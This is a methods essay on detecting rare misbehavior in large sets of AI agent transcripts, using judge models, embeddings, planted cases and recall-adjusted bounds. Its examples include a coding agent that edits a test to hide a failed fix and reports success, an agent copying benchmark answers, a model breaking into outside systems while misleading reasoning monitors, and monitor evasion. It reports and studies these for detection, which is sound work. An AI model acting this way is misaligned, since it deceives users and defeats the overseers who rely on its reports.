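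Much of the rubric deals with borderline cases. Fixing a test that is wrong doesn't count, as long as the test can still catch the same errors. Deleting the line that failed does count, even if the agent admits it or restores the line later. The judge must also ignore the agent's claim that a check is irrelevant. That rule would matter for the payment form, because an agent that changes a test to hide a failure may well call the test outdated.

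Claude Fable drafted the rubrics from short descriptions and annotated transcripts, and the researchers rewrote them by hand. The researchers then ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions and checked the cases the judge rated severe. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions, so 100 sessions would contain about two examples. But a random 100 of the company's transcripts would have only a 2% chance of containing an edited test, so the company would have to construct its own known cases.

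Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, collect advice on rubrics from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation organization METR and others. They recommend giving the judge examples that fit and examples that don't, along with context missing from the transcript, such as the intended solution to a task. They also recommend having the judge explain its reasoning before its verdict and cite the relevant passage, because judges sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. Some judges start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it.

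### Keywords, embeddings and judge models

Keyword search takes very little compute and works well for text with a fixed form, such as an error message. To find refusals in cybersecurity tests, Dubois and colleagues searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others because the models, especially those of different generations, worded their refusals differently. An agent that hides an edited test is even less likely to use a word that reveals the edit. Searching its actions is more promising, since ordinary code can list every transcript in which a test file changed.

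Embedding search ranks outputs by their closeness to a query, so it can find a case that shares no words with the description. But embeddings often represent topic better than behavior, so a query about changing a test to make failing code pass would probably return many honest changes to tests.

A judge model can consider the request, the failed repairs and the final report together. If the transcripts average 30,000 tokens each, the company has three billion tokens to process. That would cost $3,000 at $1 per million tokens and $15,000 at $5.

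| Method | Cost of one search of 100,000 transcripts | Cases it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords or code | Almost nothing | Other wording, or an edit made in an unexpected way |
| Embeddings | Little, after about $15,000 to summarize and embed every action | Cases that resemble honest work |
| Judge model | $3,000–15,000 for each new rubric | Behavior outside the rubric, or evidence deep in a long transcript |

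A judge's recall can be much lower on long transcripts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognized 84–88% of the successes in the shortest third of the transcripts but only 18–48% in the longest third. Two of the judges used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so current models may do better, and Ameur and colleagues caution that length may not be the cause. Still, an agent that edits a test after three failed repairs produces a longer transcript than one that succeeds immediately, so the company could overestimate its judge's recall for this behavior if it measured recall on typical transcripts. Splitting long transcripts into parts can help, but the judge also needs to see the request and the failed repairs to recognize the edit as cheating.

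Analysts can save money by discarding most outputs with a cheap filter before a judge reads the rest. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases where a model broke into an outside company's systems. A model can't do this without connecting to those systems, so Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. This left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review.

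Similarly, the bug-fixing company could send its judge only the transcripts in which a test file changed. If there are 10,000, running the judge costs a tenth as much. But this filter excludes any run in which the agent left the test file alone and changed a setting so that the test no longer ran.

A gap in the first stage can hide serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on July 23 and found three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic used an AI agent to search quickly, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found a fourth break-in in that set in August, while preparing transcripts for outside investigators.

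### Docent and Inspect Scout

Two existing tools support this kind of search. One is Transluce's Docent, described in *Analysis Plans*. A coding agent writes a script of queries and readings. A query selects transcripts by their recorded data, such as the model or the task. A reading calls a language model separately for each row the query returns, so applying a rubric to 100 transcripts takes 100 calls. Another reading can then put all 100 answers into one prompt and have a model group them by cause.

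Processing each transcript in a separate call protects rare cases, since no transcript has to share space with others. The grouping step can still drop a case that appears only once, so an analyst should also read the individual answers. Docent stores the results of each step and reruns only the steps that have changed, so rewording the rubric means processing every transcript again, but revising the grouping does not.

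UK AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analyzing transcripts. It runs "scanners", which UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes as functions that take part of a transcript and return a result. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documents scanners that match keywords and others that ask a language model a question. A scanner can read everything or only certain parts, such as the agent's own messages, and the software can compare the scanner's results with human labels during the scan.

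After their keyword search failed, Dubois and colleagues wrote a model-based scanner in Scout that sorts transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 labeled samples, it reached an F1 score of 0.998 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged outputs that are true cases. But when the researchers read the results, they found that some models had given up and claimed the task was unsolvable, which their definition didn't cover. They added this behavior to the category of indirect refusals.

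They also advise checking a sample of the transcripts that a scanner did not flag, because reading only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not missed cases.

### Why most hits are false alarms

The prevalence of a behavior largely determines what a judge's hits are worth. Let p be the prevalence, r the judge's recall and f its false-alarm rate, the share of honest outputs that it flags by mistake. Then:

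precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose the judge has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. Refusals can be common enough for such a judge to work well. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a study of 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, found one agent that refused in 10% of its attempts. At lower prevalences, false alarms take over:

| Prevalence | True cases flagged in 100,000 outputs | False alarms | Precision |
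|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.02% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |

The company would find 18 of its 20 edited tests among about 1,018 flagged transcripts. Reading the flagged transcripts would take 85 hours, compared with four years for the whole collection. For half of the flagged transcripts to be true cases, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.018%, or about one in 5,500 transcripts without edited tests.

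Measured false-alarm rates can be much higher than 1%. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports how reliably a judge recognized three kinds of violation in 855 test items involving agents with memory. The last column applies the same rates to 100,000 honest outputs:

| Violation | Recall | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 98% | 12% | 12,000 |
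| Authorization | 86% | 3.3% | 3,300 |
| Appropriateness | 75% | 0.4% | 360 |

The judge missed a smaller share of confidentiality violations than of any other kind, but it also raised the most false alarms about confidentiality, many of them probably about routine professional work. A single overall accuracy figure would not show these differences.

A second judge can remove most false alarms. Suppose it reads only the 1,018 flagged transcripts, has 90% recall and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, about 16 true cases and 20 false alarms remain, which a person can read in three hours. The second judge misses about two more cases of edited tests, so overall recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Because it reads so few transcripts, the company can afford to use its most capable model for this step.

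### When two judges make the same mistakes

The figure of 20 false alarms is optimistic because the second judge may repeat the first judge's mistakes. The first judge wrongly flagged all 1,000 honest transcripts that reach the second, perhaps because the agent changed an outdated test after several failed repairs. If the second judge also flags half of them, 500 false alarms remain and reading the hits takes 43 hours. If it flags all of them, the second check removes no false alarms.

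In the analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite, the three judges' verdicts remained correlated among transcripts with the same true outcome and similar length. Two of the judges used the same underlying model. Ameur and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can't work out the size of this dependence from three judges' verdicts alone, and so needs human labels or other outside evidence.

Shared errors also limit how many missed cases a second judge can catch. If the company ran both judges on every transcript and read whatever either one flagged, judges with independent errors would together miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the edited tests, but they would also raise about 3,000 false alarms. If both judges missed the same cases, they would still miss 10%.

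Running the same judge several times and taking a majority vote makes errors more likely on cases the judge usually gets wrong. If the judge detects a particular edited test 90% of the time, a majority of three calls detects it 97% of the time, but if it detects a harder case only 40% of the time, the majority detects it 35% of the time. For rare behavior, it would be safer to flag a transcript when any of the three calls does, which raises 40% to 78%, and then use a second check to filter out the extra false alarms. These figures assume that the calls are independent.

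*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used Opus 5 to judge the sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different developer, to review the severe cases. GPT-5.6 Sol had to write the strongest argument that the behavior was absent before deciding whether to overrule Opus. The researchers used this review to refine the rubrics. The review could remove false findings but could not recover cases that Opus had missed.

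Using a different model may not be enough if both judges rely on the same misleading text. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5. The model's reasoning led the monitors to classify the systems as simulated, so they found no real harm. The company could therefore give its second judge only the request, the agent's actions and their results.

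For edited tests, ordinary code can provide an even more independent check by restoring the original tests and running them on the agent's final code. The result doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. A failure doesn't prove cheating, though, because the user may have asked for new behavior that fails the old test.

### Searching for unhappy users

Some searches don't require anyone to name the behavior. OpenAI searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood had worsened (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). Judge models then checked whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and grouped their diagnoses by theme.

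Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behavior. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, but the macro deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained.

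Searching conversations where violations are twice as common helps, but most violations are still in other conversations. For example, if mood worsens in 10% of conversations and violations are twice as common there, those conversations contain only 18% of all violations. Sheahan doesn't report either underlying rate. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product with its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the search.

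More capable judges had higher F1 scores, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. The same judges would have lower precision on real traffic, because problematic conversations are rarer there than in the test set.

The company's users would probably react too late. A user is satisfied when the agent reports a bug as fixed, and may complain about the broken payment form days later in a new conversation. The company would have to link conversations about the same project to find that complaint.

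### Proposing patterns and then testing them

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, a system from the company Scale AI in which AI agents decide what to search for. "Scouts" read samples of typically 50–200 transcripts and propose patterns. An "Investigator" tests one proposed pattern, usually on the whole collection, and reports whether the evidence confirms it. A coordinating agent decides what to pursue and writes the report, which gives the prevalence of each confirmed pattern and cites examples.

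The system can also look for steps that an agent failed to take. Because a search can't match missing text, a Scout predicts what an agent that had taken the step would have written, searches for that, and compares the results with the other transcripts. In the company's data, this could find runs in which a test changed but the final report never mentioned it.

Scale's announcement, also titled *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, 2026), describes a rare behavior the system found. On SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of factual questions, an agent skipped the research, found the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face and copied the answer. It did this too rarely to make the average score look suspicious. The announcement doesn't give the number of transcripts involved.

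Sampling limits what a Scout can discover. A random sample of 200 of the company's transcripts would have a 4% chance of including an edited test, and eight Scouts with separate samples would have a 27% chance between them. Scouts can also search the whole collection for a concept, which would help if one of them searched for edited tests. Manglik and colleagues instruct the coordinating agent not to drop a pattern just because few transcripts show it, which is the right instruction for finding rare behavior.

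The evaluation mostly measures how useful the reports are for improving an agent. Six engineers who received the system's report raised a spreadsheet agent's success rate from 27% to an average of 57%. Six who received a report from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised it to an average of 43%. On harder professional tasks, neither group changed the score by much more than one percentage point. The evaluation also checks how many known patterns each report covers, but the list of patterns comes from the reports being compared, so this check can't reveal a pattern that all of them missed.

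Manglik and colleagues ran the system on collections of about 250–300 transcripts. The cost averaged about $44 for the two collections with shorter transcripts. The system's performance on 100,000 transcripts is unknown. Scale plans to offer the system to its customers, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

### Growing a search from one example

Suppose that a customer complaint leads the company to the edited test in the payment form. It can use this single case to find others:

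1. Embed the summary of the agent's edit and retrieve the 200 transcripts containing the most similar actions.
2. Label each one as an edited test or an honest change.
3. Train a small classifier on the labeled embeddings.
4. Score every transcript, label another batch and retrain.

The classifier can be as simple as logistic regression, which calculates:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is an embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Nearest-neighbor search weights every difference between embeddings equally. Training can instead put no weight on the type of app and more on whatever separates cheating from honest work, if the embedding contains that information. Labeling honest changes that closely resemble cheating is therefore as useful as labeling the true cases.

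In active learning, a model selects which examples people label next. A common rule is to label the outputs with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. With only one or two known cases, nearly all of those outputs would be honest changes. The company should start with the highest scores and move to uncertain ones once it has perhaps a dozen cases. If five of the other 19 edited tests are among the first 200 neighbors, labeling those 200 neighbors would find over 100 times as many cases as labeling 200 random outputs.

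Feng and colleagues found with their guard models that training a classifier on one failure can help it recognize related ones, but not reliably. The company could instead add its confirmed cases and near misses to the judge's rubric, which requires no training. With either method, a search that starts from a case where the agent changed a test's expected value will tend to find more cases like it, and may never find a test that the agent deleted or skipped. Starting from several different cases helps. If the transcripts contain too few, the company can find more by searching for prompts that trigger the behavior.

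### Behavior that no rubric describes

A judge can detect a problem and still fail to report it because the rubric has no category for it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its judge scored whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalized the service. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the order confirmation or the shopping cart, and it scored 113 of them as problems with the brand's voice.

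None of these notes stopped a conversation from passing, because the automatic pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores and was based only on crashes and a few fixed rules. The check caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found in one batch, and none of 23 defects in another. An "other" category would give a judge somewhere to record such cases, but someone would still have to read them.

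A broader rubric also covers more kinds of behavior. The question "Did the agent make its work look more successful than it was?" would cover edited tests, skipped tests and invented results. If it raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the second judge would have to check about 5,000 honest transcripts instead of 1,000, which is feasible. For rare behavior, Dubois and colleagues similarly recommend a broad scan first and precise labels afterwards. Transluce also suggests starting with a general rubric, such as "cases of cheating", when the analyst doesn't know exactly what to look for.

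However, a broad question depends more on the judge's ability to recognize a problem, and a capable model has already dismissed copying from a project's history as routine. User reactions avoid this weakness because a customer whose payment form still fails will complain even if no model flags the transcript. But they reveal only the harm that users notice, so they will miss the fault that the edited test was hiding if nobody triggers it.

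## Testing the analysis with planted cases and reporting what it could miss

If an analysis reports no edited tests, the collection may contain none, or the analysis may have missed all 20. The company can measure how likely a miss is by adding transcripts with a known behavior, called planted cases, and checking whether the analysis finds them.

### Following planted cases through each step

The company prepares two sets of 100 transcripts in which the agent edits a test to hide a failed repair. In the first set the cases are alike, with the same kind of edit in similar payment forms. In the second they are scattered over 100 unrelated kinds of job. The test then runs as follows:

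1. Give every planted transcript an identifier, and keep the list from everyone who tunes the analysis or reads its results.
2. Plant some honest test changes in the same kinds of job, so that a method can't succeed by flagging every changed test.
3. Add 1, 5, 20 or 100 cases from one set to the 100,000 transcripts and run the whole analysis.
4. After each step, look up every identifier. Does the facet summary mention the edit? Do edited tests make up most of the case's cluster? Does the cluster's label mention them? Does the final report?
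5. Remove the cases and repeat with another number, another random draw and the other set.

Each number of planted cases needs its own run, because cases planted together would form one larger group. The model summarizes each transcript separately, so the company can reuse the summaries and embeddings and repeat only the steps from clustering onward. If real cases of edited tests turn up in the same cluster as the planted ones, finding them is enough to justify the effort.

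The test needs repeated draws because 20 nearly identical cases tend to succeed or fail together, so one run with 20 of them is closer to one trial than to 20. The figures below are invented averages over 20 draws. They show the share of planted cases still visible after each step, counting only cases that also passed every earlier step.

| Planted cases (invented results) | In the summary | In a cluster of their own | In the label | In the report |
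|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, alike | 80% | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| 20, alike | 80% | 72% | 68% | 12% |
| 100, alike | 80% | 78% | 78% | 74% |
| 5, scattered | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20, scattered | 80% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| 100, scattered | 80% | 20% | 12% | 8% |

The largest drop in a row shows which step to repair first. With 20 similar cases, the report keeps only 12/68, or 18%, of the labeled cases, so the company should change the report's instructions. With 20 scattered cases, most of the loss occurs in clustering, so a better report prompt would recover almost nothing. The summaries mention the edit, but the embeddings probably still reflect the topic of the job. A company that tested only with 100 similar cases would conclude that its analysis works.

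Hardly any scattered cases reach the last two steps, so the table gives little evidence of how well those steps would handle them. The company can test labeling separately by giving the model a hand-made cluster of 1,000 transcripts that includes 20 cases of edited tests. It can also use the same planted cases to test the other methods, for example by counting how many a judge model flags or how many rank among the 1,000 oddest transcripts.

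The 12% in the table is an average, so it could mean that the report described the group in three of the 20 runs and omitted it in the other 17. One mention is enough to start an investigation, so the company should also record how often the report included at least one case. Zhong and colleagues judge Hodoscope mainly by how soon a reader reaches a first case. They chose not to score it by precision and recall because it proposes actions for people to review rather than labeling them.

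For the report step, *ReadingMachine* (2026), which describes a system for synthesizing large collections of documents, offers a check that needs no planted cases. Once a theme has a summary, a model compares it with every finding assigned to that theme, lists the ones that are missing, and rewrites the summary to include them. The check is deliberately strict, so it also lists some findings that the summary does cover. The rewrite could drop other findings, so it's worth running the check again afterward. The check can't recover a finding that an earlier step lost.

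A change meant to improve the analysis can also make it worse. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a judge's instructions, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%, both at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus too narrowly on those forms of cheating. The company should therefore retest after every change, using planted cases that it did not consult when making the change.

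### When planted cases are too easy

People who plant cases usually know how the detector works, and they tend to plant cases it can find. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a detector for agents that reach an answer by a defective process when extracting data from technical datasheets. The detector found all 50 planted failures, but the researchers had created them by withholding the tools whose use its two rules check, so the paper describes this recall as "by construction". An agent that used its tools on the wrong document would pass both rules.

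A fairer test can give a much lower detection rate. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a detector that checks the results of an agent's tool calls against rules learned from normal runs, such as that a price must be positive. It flagged 79.6% of the faults injected by a benchmark. Detection fell to 46% in a second test, where the faults were based on a published classification of real incidents and written by someone who had not seen the kinds of rule the detector uses. If the company's recall fell in the same proportion, 40% on planted cases would mean about 23% on real ones.

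Planting can also leave traces that have nothing to do with the behavior. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods that audit agents, set five conditions for a planted fault to count as evidence:

1. It corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. A simple method that looks only for traces of the planting can't find it.
3. Runs with and without planted faults are otherwise similar.
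4. The labels don't depend on any detector.
5. People have confirmed that the fault is real.

Neither of Zhao and colleagues' two sets of planted faults met all five conditions. In one set, they had changed a recorded link between two steps of a run, which broke a pattern that every unaltered run followed. A method that looked only for the broken pattern found the faults perfectly. They could not determine whether the other set met the first three conditions, and neither set has yet met the fifth. They therefore do not count the results on planted faults as evidence.

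They found a similar flaw in data they had not planted. One task was to spot permissions that an agent did not need. In one of six data sources, the permission the agent needed always came first, so a rule based only on order could find all 510 unneeded ones without an error.

The company can check its own planted cases by training a simple classifier to tell them apart from ordinary transcripts using only length, date, formatting and similar details. If the classifier succeeds, the company should make new cases.

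Recordings of real misbehavior can be used to make more natural planted cases. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut recorded agent sessions just before the agent misbehaved and had other models write the next turn. Nine leading models responded acceptably only 26.7% of the time, so situations in which one agent misbehaved often lead others to misbehave too. The company could restart its agent from the point just before the edit in the payment form, let it finish the job many times, and keep the runs in which it edits the test. It would first have to restore the project's files, which Min and colleagues didn't need to do because they graded only the next turn. These cases would still resemble the one the company already knows, so it should add others written by someone who has not seen the rubric.

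### What Clio's 94% measures

Clio's published test also uses synthetic data, but it measures something different, which is how often Clio puts conversations in the right broad category. Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide them into narrower topics and write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without being given the categories. The researchers then gave it the 20 categories and had it assign each cluster to the best match. Clio put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, in 18 categories, it put 84% in the right category. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness and to overlap between the categories.

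Clio's 94% accuracy is good evidence that it can measure the main topics in a collection, but almost no evidence of how it handles a category with 20 members. Misplacing all 20 members would lower the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, or by 0.02 in a collection of 100,000. The 20 categories averaged 974 conversations each, and 94% accuracy allows about 1,170 errors, so Clio could have misplaced an entire average-sized category and still achieved that score.

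A macro average, which scores each category separately and weights them all equally, would reveal such a loss. If a test had 21 categories and Clio missed one completely, average recall would fall by almost five percentage points, however small that category was. Tamkin and colleagues report macro-averaged scores of 0.93 to 0.96, depending on the language, but these cover the same 20 broad categories, so they don't show what would happen to a small one.

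Giving Clio the correct categories also makes the test much easier, since an analyst looking for unknown behavior has no such list. In a separate run without the list, Clio created its own top-level categories, and the researchers judged most of them sensible. But it placed a significant fraction of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

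A test for rare cases would have added categories of 1, 5, 20 and 100 conversations, withheld their names, and reported recall for each size. It would also have included conversations on ordinary topics in which Claude behaved unusually, since the published test varies only what the user asks about.

Anthropic used planted material to test one part of Clio, the model that checks cluster descriptions for private information. Staff and models inserted fictional private details into real descriptions to produce 630 examples, and another 607 examples had no such details. The checker classified 98% of all the examples correctly. Because about half of them contained private details, the 98% doesn't measure how many of the checker's warnings would be correct when such details are rare. A similar test could measure how often the labeling model mentions an edited test.

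### A test with small planted groups

In *Identifying Emerging Concepts in Large Corpora*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) planted much smaller groups. They started with 207,413 texts from newspapers and magazines published between 1900 and 1911, and shuffled the sentences across years to remove any real trends. They then chose eight words that later acquired a new meaning, such as "mouse" for the computer device. They had GPT-4 write between 10 and 200 sentences for each new meaning, and spread these evenly over the years after 1900. The smallest groups therefore had a prevalence of about 0.005%, a quarter of the prevalence in the edited tests.

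Their own method divides a two-dimensional map of the embeddings into 160,000 squares and looks for places that became denser than they were in the reference year. It had a higher F1 score than two clustering methods, HDBSCAN and DPMeans, at every group size, and the gap was especially large for very small groups. This supports comparing time periods to find new behaviors.

The researchers used the known answers to tune each method separately for every group size, which favored all three methods. The planted sentences may also have been easy to spot, since GPT-4's style presumably differs from that of a 1905 newspaper. Ma and Nyarko acknowledge that results on synthetic text may not carry over to real documents. They could not measure recall on a real collection because nobody has a complete list of the concepts it contains.

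### Estimating missed cases from two methods

Without a complete list, the company can still estimate how many real cases it has missed by comparing two methods. Suppose that a rubric search finds 12 edited tests, reading outliers finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. Together they have found 14 different cases. The rubric search found 4 of the 6 cases that outlier reading found, which suggests a recall of two thirds. If its 12 cases are two thirds of the total, the total is:

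12 × 6 / 4 = 18

About four edited tests would then still be missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many reappear in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that the two methods are independent, so that a case found by one is no more or less likely than the rest to turn up in the other. In practice some cases are obvious to both. Say 10 of the 20 edited tests are obvious and 10 are well hidden, and the methods have these chances of finding each case:

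| | Rubric search | Outlier reading | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 obvious cases | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 10 hidden cases | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected number found | 12 | 6 | 4.8 |

The estimate is now 12 × 6 / 4.8 = 15, although the true total is 20. The estimate is too low when the two methods tend to find the same cases, because this increases the overlap, and too high when each finds mainly the cases that the other misses. An underestimate is more likely here because both methods may depend on the same summaries or on similar models. The calculation also leaves out cases that neither method could ever find.

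The estimate is also uncertain because the counts are small. With three shared cases instead of four, it would be 24, and with five it would be about 14. The company also has to confirm every case before counting, because false alarms that appear on only one list would inflate the estimate.

The methods must also look for the same thing. The study that introduced DeliberationBank used two definitions of a minority opinion, one based on an outlier score and the other on whether people described their own opinion as unusual. For the question about tariffs, the outlier score selected 108 of 1,000 opinions. The published overlap figures imply that about 110 people described their own opinion as unusual and that only 18 opinions were in both groups. Those 18 are 9% of the opinions in either group, and two unrelated selections of the same sizes would share about 12. For the question about AI in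 daily life, the overlap was just under 10%.

The two definitions measure different things. One person who felt in the minority had written only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and more data was needed, which many others also thought. Another made the very unusual argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but did not feel in the minority. An analyst who treated the groups as two searches for the same opinions would get an absurd estimate of 108 × 110 / 18 = 660 minority opinions out of 1,000.

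The same could happen with transcripts. A search for edited tests and a list of strange runs have different targets, so the company should count only the confirmed edited tests in each.

### Replacing "not observed" with a bound

Suppose the company also searches all 100,000 transcripts for cases in which the agent deleted a user's files, and finds none. The rule of three would put the prevalence below 3/n, but only if the search never missed a case. If the search has recall r, it detects a deletion in a share p × r of outputs, where p is the true prevalence. The rule therefore limits p × r to 3/n, which gives:

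p < 3 / (n × r)

The company must measure recall over the whole process, from the transcript to the person who reads the results. If it plants 20 deletions and the search finds 8, the recall is 40%. With only 20 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%, and a cautious report would use the low end.

| Recall | Upper bound on deletions per 100,000 transcripts |
|---|---|
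| 100% | 3 |
| 40% | 7.5 |
| 19% | 16 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 0% | no bound |

The sentence "we did not observe any deleted files" could then become "We found no deleted files. Our search found 8 of 20 planted cases, so the true rate could be as high as 16 per 100,000." This upper limit still depends on how closely the planted deletions resemble real ones, and it applies only to jobs like those in the collection.

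Recall has to be measured on planted cases that are about as similar to one another, or as scattered, as real cases of the behavior would be. For an analysis based on clusters, the invented table gives a recall of 74% for 100 similar cases and 0% for 20 scattered ones. Using the 74% figure for a scattered behavior would produce an unsupported, low upper bound on its frequency.

### Rules for the report

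*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using the frequency of each kind of failure to help decide which to measure first, and its consequences and the cost of repair to set the final priority. It also advises reviewers to include apparent successes in which the agent skipped verification. This matters when the agent has edited tests, because it reports every such case as a success.

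The company's report could begin with a table like this one, also invented, sorted by severity and then by count:

| Finding | Severity | Confirmed cases | Estimate for 100,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a test and reported the bug as fixed | Severe | 14 | About 18, probably more |
| Deleted a user's files | Severe | 0 | Fewer than 16 |
| Left debugging messages in the code | Minor | 3,100 | About 3,400 |

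Behaviors that occurred once need their own list, giving each one's transcript identifier, relevant step and severity rating. If they share a table with common findings, someone will eventually cut the rows with a count of 1 to save space. The prompts described earlier can keep these cases separate from the start.

Readers also need to know which choices produced the result. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, warn that using language models to interpret transcripts gives analysts a lot of freedom, which makes the results harder to reproduce and audit. Their tool stores the task description and the list of behaviors in a reusable file, and takes the judge models and other settings separately. The company should publish the equivalent information: the question behind the facet summary, the number of clusters, the minimum cluster size, the rubric, the judge model, and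 the score above which someone read a transcript.

It should also state how much material dropped out at each stage, and how much of that anyone read:

- transcripts excluded before the analysis, such as crashed or incomplete runs
- transcripts that the software cut off at a length limit
- outputs in HDBSCAN's noise bin
- clusters below the minimum size, including any removed for privacy
- flagged transcripts that a second judge rejected

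The first is easy to overlook because it happens during routine preparation. Dubois and colleagues, for example, removed empty and incomplete runs before they looked for refusals. If the company did the same, it would lose any run that crashed after the agent had edited a test.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading more conversations from rare but critical categories. If mental health crises make up 5% of conversations, an analyst might make them half of the sample. The analyst must then weight the results or report each category's rate separately.
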